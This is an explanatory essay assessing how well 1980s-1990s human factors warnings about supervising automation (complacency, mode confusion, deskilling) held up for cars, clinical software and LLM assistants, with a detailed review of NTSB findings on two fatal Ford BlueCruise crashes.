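# How accurate were earlier automation researchers' predictions about AI deployment?

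## The warnings and the systems that came later

Human factors is the study of how people perform when they work with machines, and of how to design for them. From about 1980, researchers in this field studied the job of watching an automated system and stepping in when it goes wrong, which computers had made common. They looked at autopilots and industrial control rooms, and warned that people do this job badly. They argued that supervisors' attention drifts, that they lose track of what the machine is doing, that their skills fade without practice, and that they tend to have to take over at a bad moment. Since then, carmakers, hospitals and software companies have given versions of this job to far more people than have ever flown airliners or run refineries.

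### A machine that works and a person who watches

Automation means giving a machine, usually a computer, a function that a person used to perform. A person usually still sets the machine's goals, monitors it, and corrects it or takes over. Engineers call this supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy's report on a US National Research Council workshop, *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, defined it as the human work of starting, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically.

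An airline pilot at cruise spends hours monitoring the autopilot. The pilot enters a route and an altitude, then reads the instruments to confirm that the autopilot follows them. *Flight-Deck Automation* (Wiener and Curry, 1980) describes a crash in which this monitoring failed. On a clear night in December 1972, an Eastern Airlines L-1011 was approaching Miami when a landing-gear light failed to come on. Air traffic control sent the aircraft west at 2,000 feet, on autopilot, while the crew looked into the problem. The captain and first officer pulled out the lamp to check it and had trouble putting it back. Meanwhile, the autopilot disengaged and the aircraft began a slow descending spiral. An altitude chime sounded, and the crew had a full set of instruments, but nobody noticed the descent before the aircraft hit the ground.

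Aviation met such problems early because it had strong reasons to automate early. Microprocessors had become small and cheap, and investigators attributed more than half of aircraft accidents to human error, so removing the human was tempting. The price of jet fuel also rose from about 38 cents a gallon in 1978 to 70 cents by the end of 1979, and Wiener and Curry cited an analysis of one large US airline in which a 3% fuel saving could raise profits by 23%. Researchers could see what went wrong between pilots and their equipment from accident investigations, a confidential reporting system run by NASA, simulator studies and airline training departments. Few other trades had comparable records.

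Process control means running plants that produce electricity, fuel, steel or paper. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Nuclear and Process Control Plants* describes these plants as large, complex, risky and highly automated. Their operators often work at a distance from the equipment and know its condition only through instruments. On 28 March 1979, a feedwater pump failed at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the reactor shut down. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure but stuck open, so the reactor lost coolant. The operators had to intervene with no indication that the valve had stuck and no instrument showing the coolant level.

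### Who gave the warnings

Earl Wiener of the University of Miami and Renwick Curry of NASA's Ames Research Center acknowledged in their 1980 paper that automation could make flying safer. They credited the ground proximity warning system, which alerts a crew flying too close to terrain, with a dramatic fall in crashes into terrain since Congress required it in 1974, even though pilots complained about its false alarms. They argued that engineers could by then automate almost any cockpit function, so the question had become whether to do so. They also distinguished automating control, which leaves the person monitoring the computer, from automating monitoring, as a warning system does, so that the computer monitors the person. A designer can automate much of one and little of the other. This distinction is also useful well outside the cockpit.

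Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants. In her five-page paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she observed that designers who think operators are unreliable try to eliminate them, yet leave them the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. She also observed that an automatic controller is installed because it does the job better than a person, but a person is then asked to check that it is doing the job well.

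By the early 1990s, airliners carried flight management systems, computers that can fly a programmed route from takeoff to landing. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, at Ohio State University, studied how pilots coped with them. In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (1993), they repeated Wiener's remark that crews in these cockpits most often ask what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. They added a fourth question: how did we get into that mode?

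Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris of Texas Tech University studied the problem in a laboratory experiment, which they reported in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Participants navigated with the help of an expert system, a program that gives advice in place of a human specialist, and then had to manage when it failed.

In 1997, Raja Parasuraman of the Catholic University of America and Victor Riley of the Honeywell Technology Center brought the scattered findings together and sorted them by what people do with automation. Misuse is relying on it too much, and disuse is neglecting it. They used "abuse" for designers and managers automating a function without regard to its effects on the people around it. This third category matters for fairness because it puts some of the blame for a supervisor's lapse on whoever designed the supervisor's job.

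Stephen Casner of NASA Ames, Edwin Hutchins of the University of California San Diego and the design researcher Donald Norman applied the lessons to cars. Introducing their joint paper, *The Challenges of Partially Automated Driving*, Norman (2016) wrote that Bainbridge had made the argument first, that he had made it himself in 1990, and that nothing had changed. The paper soon needed a correction because it had presented the 1988 crash of an Airbus A320 at an air show as a fight for control between crew and automation. John Lauber, a former member of the US accident investigation board who had also been Airbus's chief product safety officer, pointed out that the captain had deliberately flown the aircraft so low and with so little energy that it could not clear the trees. Norman admitted that the three had repeated rumours without rereading the accident report, but held that the argument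 stood without the example. He is probably right, though much of this literature relies on accident stories, and a story that suits the thesis is easy to pass on unchecked. Casner and Hutchins (2019) returned to the subject in *What Do We Tell the Drivers*, which took up minimum training standards for people who drive partially automated cars.

### The problems and their names

**Automation complacency** means checking an automated system less than its actual failure rate warrants, usually after it has performed well for a long time. For example, a shopper whose supermarket till has been right for months stops reading the receipt and misses a double charge. But if the till errs only once in a decade, skipping the receipt is a sensible way to save time, so an observer needs to know the failure rate to judge whether the shopper is complacent.

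**Automation bias** is following wrong automated advice (a commission error) or missing a problem because the system did not flag it (an omission error). Linda Skitka used these terms for the two errors in *Automation*, a report for NASA. A driver makes a commission error by following the satnav past a "road closed" sign, and a writer makes an omission error by leaving "form" in place of "from" because the spellchecker did not underline it. Some later writers use "automation bias" more broadly. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, use it for over-reliance on an automated system in general, which includes much of what human factors researchers mean by complacency. The narrower sense is more useful here because a remedy for inattention may not help a person who looks carefully and then defers to the machine.

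**Disuse** is ignoring or switching off automation that would have helped, such as removing a smoke alarm's battery because burnt toast keeps setting it off. Parasuraman and Riley named false alarms as the common cause, but there are others. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, described paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so undermined their potential benefits to the mills.

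**Mode confusion** is a false belief about which functions an automated system is performing. Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005) gives the example of a universal remote control. You press the power button to start the DVD player, but the television turns off because the remote was in TV mode. The button does different things in different modes, and nothing you did showed which mode the remote was in. Unlike the remote, a flight management system can change modes by itself, as Sarter and Woods stressed, for instance on reaching a programmed altitude, so a pilot can lose track of the mode without touching anything.

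The **out-of-the-loop problem** is that people take over a task more slowly or less well when they have been monitoring it instead of doing it. If a phone battery dies halfway across a strange city, a driver who has been following spoken directions must first work out where the car is, while a driver who had been using a paper map would already know. The first driver may read maps well but lacks an up-to-date picture of the situation, which takes time to build. Bainbridge reported that operators who ran their plants by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

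**Deskilling** is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. Many adults who could once do long division on paper now use a calculator and would struggle without it. Their children may never have learned to do it fluently. This needs a separate name, **non-acquisition**, because the remedy is teaching rather than practice, and people who never had the skill may not realise that anything is missing.

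### Where the same job turned up later

Partial driving automation is the system that most resembles the autopilot. SAE International's standard *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels of driving automation.

| Level | Name | What the system does | Who watches the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Gives warnings or momentary help, such as emergency braking | Driver |
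| 1 | Driver assistance | Steers or controls speed | Driver |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Steers and controls speed | Driver |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Drives under set conditions and asks a person to take over when it must | System |
| 4 | High driving automation | Drives under set conditions without needing a person to take over | System |
| 5 | Full driving automation | Drives wherever a person could | System |

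The most important boundary is between Levels 2 and 3. In SAE International's *Automated Driving*, a summary sheet for the original standard, the human monitors the road up to Level 2 and the system monitors it from Level 3. Choi's *SAE Updates Its Levels of Driving Automation* says that the driver remains in charge at Levels 0 to 2. At Level 2, the car holds its lane and its distance from the vehicle ahead, so the driver has nothing to do with hands or feet for long stretches but must watch as if driving. The driver is exercising supervisory control at motorway speed, with no copilot and usually no special training. *Unsafe At Any Level* (Canellas and Haga, 2020) called the levels a liability for the design and regulation of autonomous vehicles, but they are still useful as labels for who is supposed to be watching.

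Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians alerts, image markings, risk scores or diagnostic suggestions. Older systems follow written rules. When a doctor orders a drug, the program compares the order with the patient's allergies and other prescriptions and shows a warning if a rule matches. The doctor then changes the order or overrides the warning. Image-reading software began by marking suspicious spots on scans such as mammograms for a radiologist to recheck. Newer versions learn from large collections of past images and can score a whole scan without any written rule that the radiologist could inspect. In Wiener and Curry's terms, most of this is automated monitoring, because the clinician does the work while the computer checks the patient's data and the clinician's choices. The ground proximity warning, which saved aircraft but annoyed pilots, is the closest equivalent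 in the cockpit.

Assistants built on large language models (LLMs) fit the old pattern less neatly. An LLM learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, and developers train it further to follow requests, such as answering a question or writing text or code. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, made such assistants familiar. Instead of monitoring a process as it runs, the user receives a finished paragraph or block of code and decides whether to accept it, often taking as long as they like to check it. This could make some of the old problems milder, since Bainbridge remarked that people can be impressive problem solvers when nobody is hurrying them. Supervising an AI agent is more like working in a control room. An agent is an LLM system that carries out a task in many steps with little human input. It may search for information, edit files, run programs and act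 on the results. Its supervisor must either follow a long stretch of activity or judge the outcome afterwards.

None of the researchers who gave the warnings forecast language models. Bainbridge discussed computers that advise an operator, and Parasuraman and Riley expected computers to gain in power, speed and "intelligence" (their quotation marks). But they made general claims about people and automation, and some said outright that the claims should apply in other fields. Wiener and Curry thought their generalisations might hold for medicine, telecommunications and power generation. A decade later Wiener (1990), in *Human factors of the high technology cockpit*, wrote that the cockpit findings "probably apply equally" to nuclear power, other transport, medicine and manufacturing. Claims this broad can be tested on machines the researchers never imagined, provided there are rules for scoring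 them. The question is whether the claims held for cars, clinics and language models, and whether the researchers predicted the timing and frequency of the problems as accurately as they predicted the problems themselves.

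## How an old warning can be scored

The early researchers wrote their warnings in ordinary prose, to persuade engineers and managers, and a single sentence often contains several predictions. Someone who warns that autopilots will erode pilots' manual skills may be right that the skills fade but wrong about how quickly, and may have no view on whether flying becomes more dangerous as a result. Marking the whole sentence right or wrong would hide these differences, so each prediction has to be scored separately.

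### Five kinds of claim

An **existence claim** predicts that a problem will occur. A **condition claim** predicts when it will be worse or milder, and a **size claim** predicts how large, frequent or fast it will be. A **remedy claim** predicts that a particular countermeasure will reduce the problem. A **net claim** predicts the overall effect of the automation, benefits and harms together. Some invented warnings about satnavs show the differences.

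| Kind of claim | A warning about satnavs | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Drivers who use satnavs will get worse at finding their own way | Their unaided navigation stays as good as it was |
| Condition | The loss will be worse for people who use one on every trip | Occasional users lose just as much |
| Size | After a year, users will need twice as long to find a new address unaided | After a year, they need a tenth longer |
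| Remedy | One trip a week without the satnav will prevent the loss | People who make the weekly trip lose as much as people who don't |
| Net | Drivers with satnavs will spend more time lost than drivers with paper maps | They spend less |

An existence claim is unlikely to be wrong, because once millions of people use a system, some of them will show almost any human failing. A size claim is much easier to get wrong, so a correct one is better evidence of foresight. Net claims need to be judged separately because a person can accept every existence claim in this literature and still think that automation does more good than harm. Wiener and Curry came close to that position. They listed the cockpit's new problems but also credited automation with preventing crashes.

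### One sentence taken apart

Bainbridge wrote, in an often-repeated sentence, that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention "for more than about half an hour" on a display where very little happens. She relied on laboratory studies of vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare signals.

The existence claim is that people get worse at watching a quiet display over time. It would fail if operators in working control rooms caught as many rare faults late in a watch as at the start. The first condition claim is that the quietness causes the decline, which would fail if attention faded just as fast on a busy display. The second is that motivation doesn't prevent the decline, which would fail if people with a lot at stake kept up their performance. The size claim is that effective watching lasts "about half an hour", which would fail if it typically lasted five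 minutes or three hours.

Even a sentence this definite is hard to score. Bainbridge didn't say how good attention has to be to count as "effective". Suppose a watcher catches 95% of faults in the first ten minutes and 80% in the second hour. That decline could be acceptable at some plants, so an auditor has to set the threshold before looking at the results. She also called sustained watching "impossible". If we take that literally, one person who managed it for an hour would prove her wrong, so it is fairer to read her as describing most people and to note that she overstated the point. She took the half-hour limit from the vigilance experiments, so only later evidence, from people such as drivers or radiologists, can confirm it.

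In her next sentence, Bainbridge adds a claim about the remedy, that an automatic alarm with a sound signal has to do the watching instead. This claim would be wrong if operators with alarms missed as many faults as operators without them. She had doubts about the remedy herself, and immediately asked who would notice if the alarm system stopped working. Neither this claim nor the one before it addresses whether automation makes plants more dangerous overall, so neither can be quoted as evidence that it does.

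### Verdicts and evidence

Each claim can then receive one of four verdicts:

- **Borne out:** evidence that researchers gathered after the warning, from systems in real use, shows what the author predicted.
- **Partly borne out:** the author got the direction right but the amount or the conditions wrong, or the claim holds in some fields and not others, or only simulator studies support it.
- **Not borne out:** researchers looked properly and found no effect, or the opposite one.
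- **Untestable:** no observation could count against the claim, or nobody has collected the data that could.

An author is at fault for making a claim that no observation could refute, but usually not for a lack of data to check it. When the data are missing, the verdict can change once a regulator or a company starts collecting them.

Field data should take priority over simulator data. People in a driving simulator can't get hurt, know someone is watching them, and usually meet a failure within the hour, while a car owner may go months without one. Several of the warnings concern what happens after a long run of good performance, which a short experiment can barely reproduce.

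The field's critics and defenders more or less agree that its laboratory studies can be unrealistic. De Winter and Eisma (2024), in *Ergonomics & Human factors*, accused their own discipline of repeating the same kind of laboratory experiment in unrealistic settings. Endsley and Sasangohar (2025), in *Human factors and ergonomics*, rejected most of the criticism but conceded that many academics still study undergraduates in laboratories, and that such research may miss the difficulties of real users. Simulators do have one big advantage, which is that the experimenter decides who gets the automation, so a difference between the groups has a clear cause.

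A fair test also needs a comparison with people who do the same job without the automation, because only that can show whether the automation helps. Bainbridge reported a study in which operators performed worse with a computer's help, because they made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work. In another study, people did better by hand when they had one thing to control, but better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator.

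Without that comparison, arguments about overall safety tend to go unresolved. De Winter and Eisma wrote that Tesla had ignored the research on automation's bad effects "with no indication of a significant increase in fatal accidents". Endsley and Sasangohar answered with recalls and documented deaths. They also said that nobody had data accurately comparing accident rates under Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, with those of manual driving in similar conditions. Documented deaths can show that a problem exists, but not that the system makes driving more dangerous overall, and a lack of evidence of harm means little if nobody has made the comparison. Neither side put forward evidence that could test Autopilot's net effect on safety.

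Accident records also leave out most of the occasions when a person put things right. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, argue that designed systems mostly work because their users make up for gaps in the design. They describe operating-room staff who, before each heart operation, went through an elaborate routine of assigning labels, zeroing sensors and arranging windows so that the monitors would show rapid changes in blood pressure. No accident database would contain that work, so an auditor who counts only failures will underrate human supervisors.

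### Why a good score can mislead

The best-known warnings are a biased sample. Barry Strauch (2017), in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, found that 1,800 scholarly works had cited Bainbridge's paper by November 2016, compared with 564 for Wiener and Curry's 1980 paper and 488 for Norman's 1990 paper. Strauch reasonably took the count as a sign of Bainbridge's influence. But people also return to an old warning after an accident that resembles it, and have no reason to return to one about trouble that never came. When de Winter and Eisma (2025), in *Ergonomics and human factors*, complain that the discipline is stuck in its achievements of the last century, they may partly be describing this habit. An auditor can reduce the bias by scoring every claim in a famous paper, including the ones nobody quotes. That still leaves out forgotten papers, so the hit rate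 will probably be too high.

Hindsight adds to the problem. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various outcomes were. Afterwards, when students believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it higher odds than they had. Readers of old papers can similarly credit an author with more foresight than the author had. On the website Fermat's Library, someone wrote in a note beside Bainbridge's paper that it had nothing to do with software and "Predicted everything anyway". The note's writer has a point about junior engineers who have never debugged by hand. Bainbridge mentioned a concern that the automated systems of the day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations of operators wouldn't have those skills. But she didn't predict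 everything, and some of her predictions are less secure. For example, driverless taxis are now testing her expectation that people would always have a substantial part in automated systems, which she based partly on the view that the public would not accept high-risk systems with no human component.

She was often more careful than her admirers. For example, she declined to call it an irony that computers were then reaching the limits of their capacity, because technology "has a way of catching up with such remarks".

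A warning that something "may" happen is hard to prove wrong. Bainbridge wrote that an out-of-practice operator who takes over "may set the process into oscillation", meaning that each correction overshoots and calls for another. Read literally, her claim is true if this happens once, however many other takeovers go smoothly. It is most sensible to treat such a sentence as a claim that the problem occurs, check whether investigators find it when they look, and give no credit for predicting how often it happens. Bainbridge also made blunter statements, such as that operators *will not* monitor automation effectively after it has worked acceptably for a long time. These deserve more weight when they succeed because evidence could more easily have proved them wrong.

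Questions need similar care. Wiener and Curry put many of their concerns as questions for research, and a later writer can easily restate these as forecasts. When an author answers the question, the answer counts as a claim. Bainbridge, for example, asked how a person could decide which of a computer's decisions to accept if the computer was there because human judgement wasn't good enough, and she answered that the person had "an impossible task". Elsewhere she wondered how much operators would learn about a process if a display presented it so well that they didn't have to think. She said that she was speculating, so she deserves credit for raising the question, but it shouldn't be quoted as a prediction about students who use ChatGPT.

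A warning can also look wrong because people listened to it. According to Endsley and Sasangohar, Waymo skipped partial automation because of its human factors problems and worked on full automation instead. If every carmaker had done the same, few inattentive supervisors would have been on the road, and a hasty auditor would have marked the warnings about them as false alarms. But this explanation could excuse any failed prediction, so accepting it should require a record that someone changed a design, a rule or a training course because of the warning, and preferably a comparison with people who carried on as before.

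A warning can still be tested on people who did not act on it, and they are usually easy to find. Bainbridge proposed a short period of hands-on control in each shift to keep skills alive. Thirty years later, in 2013, a Boeing 777 crashed while landing at San Francisco after its crew had let the speed fall too low. Strauch reports that the airline had required its pilots to use full automation as much as possible and had discouraged even occasional manual flying. Bainbridge's advice had not changed that airline's practice, so her prediction about fading skills could still be tested there.

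### The dispute over labels

Some critics think the central terms of this literature can't be tested. In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) used complacency as their main example. They argued that researchers who explain a lapse by "complacency" replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea down into things they can measure. They also said that such explanations can't be falsified and that people easily stretch them to cover situations they don't fit. They wanted the field to focus less on inferred states of mind and more on observable behavior.

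The charge is that such explanations can be circular. An accident investigator might say that a crew missed the descent because they were complacent, when the only evidence of complacency is that they missed the descent. Explanations based on situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on around them and what is about to happen, can have the same flaw. An investigator might say that the crew crashed because they lost situation awareness, when the only sign that they lost it is the crash.

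Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008), in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation*, replied that researchers can measure the three concepts in their title by recording behaviour and bodily signals and by asking people directly, with help from computer models. They stressed that all three are distinct from performance. A separate measure of awareness can therefore fail to predict how well people perform, which would count against the theory. This is a good reply for those three concepts, but complacency, Dekker and Hollnagel's main example, is not one of them.

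Endsley and Sasangohar cite Endsley's review of 243 studies on situation awareness. Among the studies that measured awareness objectively, 89% found that it predicted performance, with an average correlation of 0.46, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring the correlation gives about 0.21, so measured awareness was associated with roughly a fifth of the variation in performance.

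Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) criticised that review in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*. The title refers to a well-known problem. In a study of 30 people, a correlation must reach about 0.36 to count as statistically significant by the usual standard. If a reviewer averages only the significant positive results from studies of that size, the average will be at least 0.36, even if the true correlation is 0.1. Endsley and Sasangohar object that Bakdash and colleagues ignored which aspects of awareness ought to affect which aspects of performance. That defence is reasonable if researchers name the expected links in advance, but choosing them after seeing the results is what Dekker and Hollnagel complained about.

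Even so, researchers who disagree about the size of a correlation are disagreeing about a measurement that could have come out as zero. Dekker and Hollnagel are right about how people use these words after accidents, but wrong if they mean that nobody can test them. Complacency can be tested if it is defined as checking a system less often than its failure rate warrants. An experimenter can set the failure rate and record how often people check before anything goes wrong. If people check as often as they should, the prediction has failed. Calling a crew complacent without any record of how often they checked only criticizes them.

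The critics of the label "complacency" don't reject the warnings behind it. Hollnagel and Dekker's 2024 paper starts from Bainbridge's ironies and extends them to training, procedures and design. Bainbridge didn't use the word when she predicted that operators would stop monitoring effectively. Researchers can score her prediction by counting operators' glances, checks and missed faults, whatever they call the operators' state of mind.

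### Earlier audits

Ken Funk of Oregon State University and colleagues checked part of this record in a 1999 review of the problems that people had attributed to cockpit automation. They looked for evidence for and against each problem in sources such as accident reports, surveys and experiments. Some of the alleged problems had strong support, while for others the evidence was mixed or pointed the other way. This is a good way to test whether a problem exists, because the evidence can contradict a warning as well as support it. But even a lot of evidence that a problem exists doesn't show how often it occurs per flight.

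In 2012, researchers marked thirty years of Bainbridge's ironies by looking for them in three fields where technology is critical. They found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained. They also reported a new one in cloud computing, where cheap computing power let developers bypass company procedures and build systems that could be less dependable. They acknowledged that relying on published cases made it hard to determine how widespread the problems were.

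Strauch's 2017 review is the fullest defence of Bainbridge's foresight. He compared what she wrote with later accidents, and some of the matches are striking. On one cruise ship, the captain and staff captain entered the wrong sea state into the automated navigation system. When the ship began to wander, they raised the system's steering limit to quiet the alarms, then left the bridge. The second mate saw the turns growing, switched to manual steering and made them worse. The ship heeled over by 24 degrees, injuring 298 of the 4,454 people on board. Strauch wrote that events had followed Bainbridge's predictions "almost precisely", including the oscillation.

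A fair score has to check the cause as well as the outcome, and here the cause matches only in part. Bainbridge expected an operator whose skills had faded from lack of practice to cause oscillation. Strauch offers no evidence that this mate had once steered better. He does show that the mate didn't know about the settings, and he quotes the investigators' criticism of the crew's training on the navigation system. The accident therefore supports Bainbridge's worry about people who take over without knowing the state of the system, but offers little support for her claim about fading skill.

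Strauch's method has other limits. He had taken part in several of the investigations he used, including this one, so the sample partly reflects his own caseload. He also didn't count the occasions when a mate took the wheel and steadied the ship. His accidents can therefore show that a problem exists, but not how large it is. His own figures show that flying became much safer, even if the ironies remained "unresolved", as his title puts it. In 1983, two or three major air transport accidents a year were not uncommon in the United States. When he wrote, the most recent fatal crash of a commercial jet there was in San Francisco in 2013. He thought that better equipment, procedures, oversight and training were the likely reasons.

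Studies of forecasters in general suggest what score to expect. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected probability forecasts of political and economic events from 284 experts over about two decades. On average, the experts did little better than simple rules, such as assuming that nothing would change. Technology forecasters have a more mixed record. In 1967, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations they thought very likely by 2000. A panel convened by Richard Albright judged about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications to be right, but fewer than half of those in other fields. Albright attributed the difference to steady trends in computing that the forecasters could extend.

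Human factors researchers seldom attached a date or a probability to their warnings, so nobody can grade those warnings as strictly as Tetlock graded his experts' forecasts. But many of their existence claims rest on the limits of human attention and memory, which are steadier than technological trends. That is a reason to expect those claims to be more accurate than most forecasts. Those limits are a much weaker guide to size claims, because the frequency of a problem also depends on how often the machine fails, how it warns people and who is using it. In 1983, nobody could have known those things about a car or a chatbot that didn't yet exist.

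## Complacency in people who supervise a working system

Bainbridge's two predictions about monitoring cover different timescales. She predicted that operators would stop monitoring a system effectively after it had worked well for weeks or years. She also predicted that they could not watch a quiet display effectively for more than half an hour at a sitting, even on a machine they had never used.

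Wiener and Curry were more interested in how often the machine fails. They reasoned that people who work with very unreliable equipment expect trouble and become good at handling it, while people who work with very reliable equipment seldom have to intervene. An intermediate level "may be quite insidious", they wrote, because equipment that seems dependable may leave the operator unable to handle a failure. They didn't say what counts as intermediate, or that it was the most dangerous level. Wiener's *Cockpit Automation* (1985) later suggested that high reliability might be part of the problem, since cockpit equipment had become so dependable that he doubted pilots could monitor it effectively.

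These two ideas are compatible because the number of missed failures depends on both how often the machine fails and how often its operator misses a failure. Suppose one machine fails 100 times a year and its operator misses 1% of the failures. A second fails 10 times a year and its operator misses half. A third fails once a decade and its operator always misses it. The operators miss a larger share of failures as the machines become more reliable, but the second machine has the most missed failures, with five a year compared with one a year for the first and one a decade for the third.

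Casner, Hutchins and Norman predicted in 2016 that drivers with less to do would turn to other activities. They were predicting less far ahead than the other researchers, because Tesla had already released Autopilot in October 2015. Owners soon posted videos of themselves riding with their hands off the wheel.

### Why a supervisor looks away

A supervisor can miss a failure because their attention has faded or because it is on something else. The half-hour limit concerns fading attention, and Bainbridge took it from the British psychologist Norman Mackworth, who had studied how long wartime radar operators could keep a good watch. In his best-known test, people watched a pointer step around a blank clock face for two hours and pressed a key whenever it jumped two steps at once. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second, then barely got any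 worse.

Mackworth's watchers still caught nearly three-quarters of the signals in their second hour, which is far from the "impossible" task Bainbridge described. The half-hour figure partly reflects how Mackworth grouped his results. Later experimenters found that much of the decline came within the first 15 minutes, and sooner on demanding displays. In a driving simulator, people monitoring a partially automated car also got worse at spotting hazards over a 40-minute drive. They reported high workload and stress, so boredom was probably not the only cause.

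The second explanation is that people are attending to something else, so it doesn't require their attention to fade. Wiener and Curry observed in their design guidelines that monitoring usually comes second to tasks in which events require a response. People with several jobs look most often at the ones that keep requiring action, so they look less often at an automated job that is going well.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people on a simple flight simulation on a personal computer. The participants kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand, while the computer monitored a set of gauges for faults. The computer missed some faults, which the participants had to catch themselves. The share of faults the computer caught stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and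 switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

After about 20 minutes, the people with constant automation were catching far fewer of the computer's misses than the others. The commonly quoted average detection rates are 33% for the constant groups and 82% for the others. When the gauges were the only task, people caught the misses very efficiently, however reliable the computer was. This is the best evidence that the participants had divided their attention between tasks rather than stopped paying attention. It also helps to explain why, in an earlier experiment with simulated air traffic control, people with a computer aid were no worse at detecting problems than people without one, since watching the traffic was their only task.

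*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the same kind of experiment, with 24 adults, in more detail. Sixteen faults occurred in each ten-minute block. The computer caught 14 of them at its high setting and nine at its low setting, and each fault it missed stayed on the screen for up to ten seconds. Someone who glanced at the gauges at a random moment would have seen a missed fault at most about 3% of the time at the high setting (two faults of ten seconds each in 600 seconds) and 12% at the low setting. The joystick task needed correcting almost continuously, so someone who glanced at it would nearly always have seen something to correct.

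The researchers were surprised to find no significant difference between the high and low constant groups. If people had been weighing those odds, the participants with the worse computer should have checked more and caught more. The researchers had expected constancy itself to matter, because they thought people form an early opinion of a machine that always behaves the same way and then stop revising it. The result fits that idea, but with 24 people spread over four conditions, they could easily have missed a real difference. When they switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but never caught up.

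The experiment has two weaknesses as a test of complacency. The researchers told participants to concentrate on the other two tasks, so participants neglected the monitoring partly because they were following instructions. The researchers also counted how many faults participants missed, not how often they checked the display. Neville Moray, an engineering psychologist, objected that a person who checks a display at the best possible rate will still miss some failures, so a miss doesn't prove that anyone checked too little. Even so, the computer missed seven faults every ten minutes at its low setting, and a participant who watched that happen for two hours had little reason to trust it. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the later research in 2010 and concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete for attention, that experts show it as well as beginners, and that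 simple practice doesn't eliminate it.

### Two crashes in hands-free Fords

BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved motorways as long as they watch the road. A camera on the steering column tracks their gaze. In early 2024, two Mustang Mach-Es running BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles, killing three people in total. In both cars, neither the driver nor the system braked or steered before the impact. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crashes together, and its *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) includes unusually good evidence of where the drivers were looking.

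The first driver was heading home to Houston at about 75 mph on a lit, straight and nearly empty road in San Antonio. He was using the car's central screen for directions to a charging station. A Honda had stopped in his lane, and he had a clear view of it for about 12 seconds. In the last five seconds, he looked at the screen three times, for 1 to 1.6 seconds each, and at the road three times, for a total of one second. He later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road. Shortly before, another driver had changed lanes to avoid the same Honda.

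The driver's glances at the road were too short to detect the hazard. The NTSB cited laboratory work in which people watched very brief clips of road scenes. When only 1% of the scenes contained a hazard, viewers missed 57% of the sudden, obvious hazards. A driver whose car has covered hundreds of miles without incident expects hazards to be even rarer.

The car warned the driver twice to look at the road, 29 and 8 seconds before the impact. BlueCruise gives its first warning after the driver has looked away for five seconds, but a glance at the road as short as 0.2 seconds resets the timer. The NTSB estimated that the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. The system still classified him as attentive during the final five seconds, with medium to high confidence.

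The second driver hit two stopped cars in a Philadelphia work zone at 3:16 a.m. She was driving at about 72 mph where the limit was 45, and investigators estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, around twice the legal limit of 0.08. The camera recorded her as looking through the windscreen throughout the last five seconds before the crash, but a still image showed her holding a dark rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators had a man sit in the same position in a similar car and look at a phone held there, the system classified his gaze as directed at the windscreen every time.

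The NTSB gave the probable cause of the San Antonio crash as distraction, probably from the navigation screen, that stemmed from overreliance on the automation. It listed the car's failure to detect the Honda as a contributing factor. For the Philadelphia crash, it blamed the effects of alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, along with distraction, probably from a phone, that also stemmed from overreliance. It listed the driver's speed and Ford's poor integration of its speed controls as contributing factors.

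Dekker and Hollnagel's objection that complacency is a circular explanation mostly doesn't apply to the San Antonio finding. The investigators had a record of the driver's glances and of two earlier warnings, so they didn't have to infer his inattention from the crash. The Philadelphia finding is weaker, because a drunk driver may fail to react with or without automation, and nobody can say how she would have driven the same road by hand. Some of the agency's older Level 2 cases are even weaker, because the agency concluded that drivers were disengaged from the fact that they hadn't responded to an obvious hazard. One exception was a crash in Mountain View, California, where the driver had been playing a game on his phone.

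The Ford's design also fits Wiener and Curry's worry about machines that seem more dependable than they are. Above 65 mph, its adaptive cruise control ignores vehicles that its sensors haven't detected moving, because Ford wanted to keep it from braking for signs and bridges. The owner's manual didn't mention this. Ford also told investigators that it wouldn't expect current automatic emergency braking to respond to a stationary vehicle at high speed at night. The San Antonio car had covered nearly 12,000 miles, and an owner can easily drive that far without meeting a stopped car in a fast lane. Each uneventful mile makes the system seem able to handle any situation.

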